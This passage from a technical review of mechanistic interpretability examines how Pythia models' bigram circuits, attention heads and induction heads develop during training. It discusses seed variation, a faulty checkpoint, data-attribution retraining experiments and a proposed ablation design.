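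Bigram searches are probably more stable than this, because a bigram subnetwork has to match the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, while the name task only requires one name to score higher than another. Chen, Jin and colleagues compared these two kinds of target using another search method. The lowest overlap between any two name circuits was 0.06 when the search only had to get the task right, and 0.34 when it had to match the full model's probabilities for all tokens. That is a large improvement, but circuits with an overlap of 0.34 can still differ in most of their connections.

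The smallest circuit found has three connections, running from the input to the first MLP layer, then to one attention head, and then to the output. By itself, it chooses the correct name 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of these connections from the full model left the model's accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. Here too, removing connections only one at a time would have hidden their importance.

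To tell a new mechanism from another version of the old one, researchers can test whether each circuit works in the other's conditions. Makou and colleagues checked that such a test can detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task in which a cue determines whether the model should copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and give a memorized answer. In six models, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components. In these models, the circuits for the two rules differed in function as well as structure.

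Repeating the search also helps find the stable part of a circuit. In Pythia 1B, 59% of the connections that occurred in all five conditions appeared in all three searches, compared with 1% of those that occurred in only one condition. A study of bigrams could therefore measure attention's share only among the parameters that most searches select. If that share still grew, differences between searches would be a much less likely explanation for the growth.

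### Other training runs

A stable measurement of one model may still describe something peculiar to that model. To allow researchers to check this, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine more versions of Pythia at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), making ten runs per size with the originals. The random seed determines both the initial parameters and the composition of the training batches, so differences between runs could come from either.

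The runs performed very similarly overall, except for the two runs of Pythia 410M with loss spikes. However, models with similar accuracy often gave different answers to individual questions. The researchers measured agreement between runs on two sets of science questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The runs therefore agreed most around when Pythia's predictions are most like a bigram model's.

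The same capability can also appear at very different times in different runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports, for all 50 runs, the first checkpoint at which the model's top prediction was correct on a given prompt. One prompt contained a sequence of numbers that started to repeat. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to continue it, but at different points in training. Some smaller models never did, and larger models learned sooner on average.

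They then tested whether attention was holding the models back. They recorded each head's attention pattern at the first successful checkpoint and imposed it on the same head at the previous checkpoint, without changing any parameters. Doing this for the 16 heads with the largest individual effects recovered most of the improvement. The earlier checkpoint could therefore already do most of what the task required, except attend to the right places. The researchers chose these heads using the same prompt they tested them on, so the effect may be smaller on new prompts.

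Bigram predictions don't require attention to earlier tokens, so we would expect their timing to vary less. Belrose and colleagues found that the random seed made almost no difference to Pythia's early loss on bigram text. The late growth of attention could be less regular, particularly if it depends on heads learning to attend to the current position.

This variation makes averages over several runs misleading. Suppose bigram prediction moves abruptly from MLP layers to attention in each of ten runs, at a different step each time. Halfway through, five runs depend only on MLP layers and five only on attention. On average, ablating either one worsens bigram prediction, which looks like spreading even though each run goes through a transfer. Researchers therefore need to analyze each run separately before averaging.

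No one has published a comparison of bigram subnetworks across seeds. Late growth in three models makes it unlikely that the trend comes from one unusual run, but Pythia 1B, the model with the most detailed results, has no extra runs. Pythia 160M is the best candidate for a replication because it has ten runs and no outliers.

### A gap in the checkpoints and a faulty one

Several of the changes described so far happen in or around the gap between steps 512 and 1,000, including the peak in bigram correlation and possibly the first strong induction heads. If two of these changes first appear at step 1,000, the public checkpoints can't show which came first. The additional runs don't help, because their checkpoints were saved at the same steps.

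The spacing between checkpoints is less of a problem late in training, because there are enough checkpoints to trace attention's share much more finely than Chang and Bergen did.

A checkpoint may also contain the wrong parameters, like Pythia 1B's at step 116,000. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* reports that the parameters at steps 115,000 and 117,000 are very similar, but those published for step 116,000 don't fit between them. EleutherAI also exported this checkpoint with a different release process from the other Pythia 1B checkpoints. The error has been there since the first upload, and users can't repair it.

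The defect is limited to this one file. Training never used the faulty parameters, so later checkpoints are fine. Studies that measure the change from one checkpoint to the next will get false results for the changes into and out of step 116,000. Studies that use a longer history have to exclude more. The study that reported the defect predicts changes from the preceding five updates, so it excluded every starting point from step 116,000 to step 121,000, as well as earlier ones whose predictions ended at the faulty checkpoint.

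Chang and Bergen's numerical results for Pythia 1B come from steps 4,000 and 143,000, so the defect doesn't affect them. If step 116,000 was among their 16 checkpoints, it would add one false point to their curves, but a trend over several late checkpoints wouldn't depend on that point. The defect also doesn't affect Yao and colleagues' neuron counts for subject–verb agreement in the same model, which come from other steps. A change that appears at one checkpoint and disappears at the next should be treated as a possible file error until the neighboring checkpoints have been examined.

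### Why order in time isn't enough

Many things change together late in training. In Pythia 1B, more heads become attention sinks while attention's share of the bigram subnetwork grows. The learning rate also falls gradually after a short warmup, so any steady late trend will correlate with it. One change may cause another, or they may all share a cause.

*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* compares the direction of each parameter's latest change in Pythia 70M with the direction of its change over the next 5,000 steps. In the query, key and value parameters, the two directions began to agree more often at around step 50,000, close to when the training loss was lowest, and agreement peaked near step 75,000. The researchers explicitly decline to conclude that either event caused the other. It would be just as premature to link this reorganization of attention parameters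 to the bigram subnetwork.

Retraining a model with one thing changed gives much stronger evidence of cause than observing checkpoints does. Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers to compute each output bit from three of 16 input bits. In normal training, the loss stayed level for long periods, then dropped suddenly as the model learned which bits to attend to. When the researchers increased attention to the correct bits throughout training, the model learned smoothly and almost immediately. In this task, then, the delay came from finding the right attention pattern. Observing that the pattern and the drop in loss appeared together wouldn't have shown that one caused the other.

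### Changing the text that builds induction heads

Interventions on language models can target the training data. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the training samples that contribute most to induction heads and previous-token heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They estimated each sample's influence on a head as

influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

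Here L(z) is the model's loss on sample z, f measures how well the head performs its function, and H describes how the loss curves around the current parameters. The gradients ∇L and ∇f are taken with respect to the head's parameters only. The product −H⁻¹∇L(z) estimates how these parameters would change if the sample had slightly more weight in training. Multiplying this by ∇f gives the estimated change in f.

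A high score is only a prediction, so they tested it by retraining the models over the period when the heads form. They kept the original settings, data order and random seeds, and made one of two changes to the samples with the highest influence, which were at most 10% of the total:

- In the deletion experiments, the model ignored the gradients from these samples.
- In the duplication experiments, the model received extra copies of them.

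Deleting the training samples that influenced induction heads delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating those samples made the heads form sooner. Deleting or duplicating the same number of random samples had little effect. As we would expect, many of the influential samples were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX documents, XML files and meaningless strings of repeated characters.

The researchers also used a language model to identify common patterns in the influential samples and write programs that generate similar text. They added this synthetic text to the training data and scored how closely the heads' attention matched the induction pattern. The table gives the scores at the end of the retraining period for synthetic text based on patterns from the smallest model's samples.

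| Model | Normal training | With synthetic text | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| Pythia 31M | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| Pythia 70M | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |

Deleting or duplicating samples has a moderate effect, and it changes when the heads form more than whether they form. The heads eventually reached similar scores in both cases, and they continued to develop even when 95% of all samples were ignored during part of the period in which they form. Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that the heads depend on the training text as a whole, and that influential samples mostly change how fast the heads form.

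Even this kind of experiment doesn't isolate a single cause, because repetitive text teaches a model other things besides induction. When the researchers changed the data, the models' ability to use long contexts rose and fell with the strength of the induction heads. This supports the idea that induction heads produce the ability, but the researchers acknowledge that the same text could also have improved it in another way. The influence score also leaves out indirect effects, such as when a sample helps an induction head by improving the previous-token head it depends on.

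A similar experiment could test whether learning longer patterns causes attention's share of the bigram subnetwork to grow. One copy of a model would continue training from step 4,000 on normal text, and another on Belrose and colleagues' artificial bigram text, which has the same word pairs but lacks longer patterns. If attention's share grew only on normal text, longer patterns would be the likely cause. If it grew equally on both, a general effect of continued training would be more likely. The two models would soon differ in many other ways, so training a third copy on a mixture of the two texts would be useful.

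Retraining can also fill gaps between the public checkpoints. For example, Chen, Luo and Pan replaced data between steps 1,400 and 1,500, where Pythia has no checkpoints. Rerunning the small models from step 512 to step 1,000 and saving a checkpoint every ten steps would show how the bigram phase ends.

### An experiment to separate transfer from spreading

The best experiment would avoid mask searches, since they vary between repeats and can build bigram predictions even from random layers. It would measure what the MLP and attention layers of the unmodified model contribute when only the current token varies. The experiment would use the ten runs of Pythia 160M and have four steps:

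1. Choose five points between step 1,000 and the end of training, and use two neighboring checkpoints at each.
2. Give the model a fixed opening token followed by a test token, and repeat this for every test token in the vocabulary. The opening never changes, so all differences between the predictions come from the test token.
3. Run the model normally, then with every attention output at the test token's position replaced by its average over all test tokens. Do the same for the MLP outputs, and finally for both.
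4. Measure how closely each set of predictions matches the bigram probabilities in the Pile, giving common tokens more weight.

The opening token is necessary because of attention sinks. If the test token came first, late checkpoints might represent it unusually just because of its position. Using averages instead of zeros prevents alignment from counting as bigram information. The run with both outputs averaged shows how much the embeddings can predict on their own.

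The whole experiment needs about 40 million tokens of input, as many as Pythia processes in 19 training steps. The table shows how the match with the bigram probabilities should change late in training under each of four explanations.

| Explanation | Attention averaged, MLP layers normal | MLP layers averaged, attention normal | Both normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Gets worse | Gets better | Little change |
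| Spreading | Little change | Gets better | Little change or better |
| Attention works on the MLP layers' output | Gets worse | Stays poor | Little change |
| Attention provides only alignment | Little change | Stays poor | Little change |

A change should count only if it is clearly larger than the difference between neighboring checkpoints. Without a real trend, all ten runs would change in the same direction only about once in 500 experiments. Repeating the test with several openings would also help, in case the model treats the start of a document as a special context.

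If attention alone became better at predicting bigrams, researchers could test what had improved by using Baherwani and colleagues' method to impose the final model's attention patterns on the checkpoint at step 4,000. If this produced most of the improvement, the value and output matrices would already have contained the word pairs by then, and the heads would only have needed to learn to attend to the current token. Otherwise, those matrices must have acquired the word pairs later.

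If the results looked like transfer, a further experiment could test whether attention's gain allows the MLP layers' role to shrink. Researchers would continue training from step 4,000 with attention's value and output matrices frozen, and compare the result with a run in which they froze the same number of parameters in later MLP layers. If the MLP layers kept their ability to predict bigrams only when the attention matrices were frozen, that would be strong evidence for transfer. If they lost it in both runs, something other than attention must be causing the loss.
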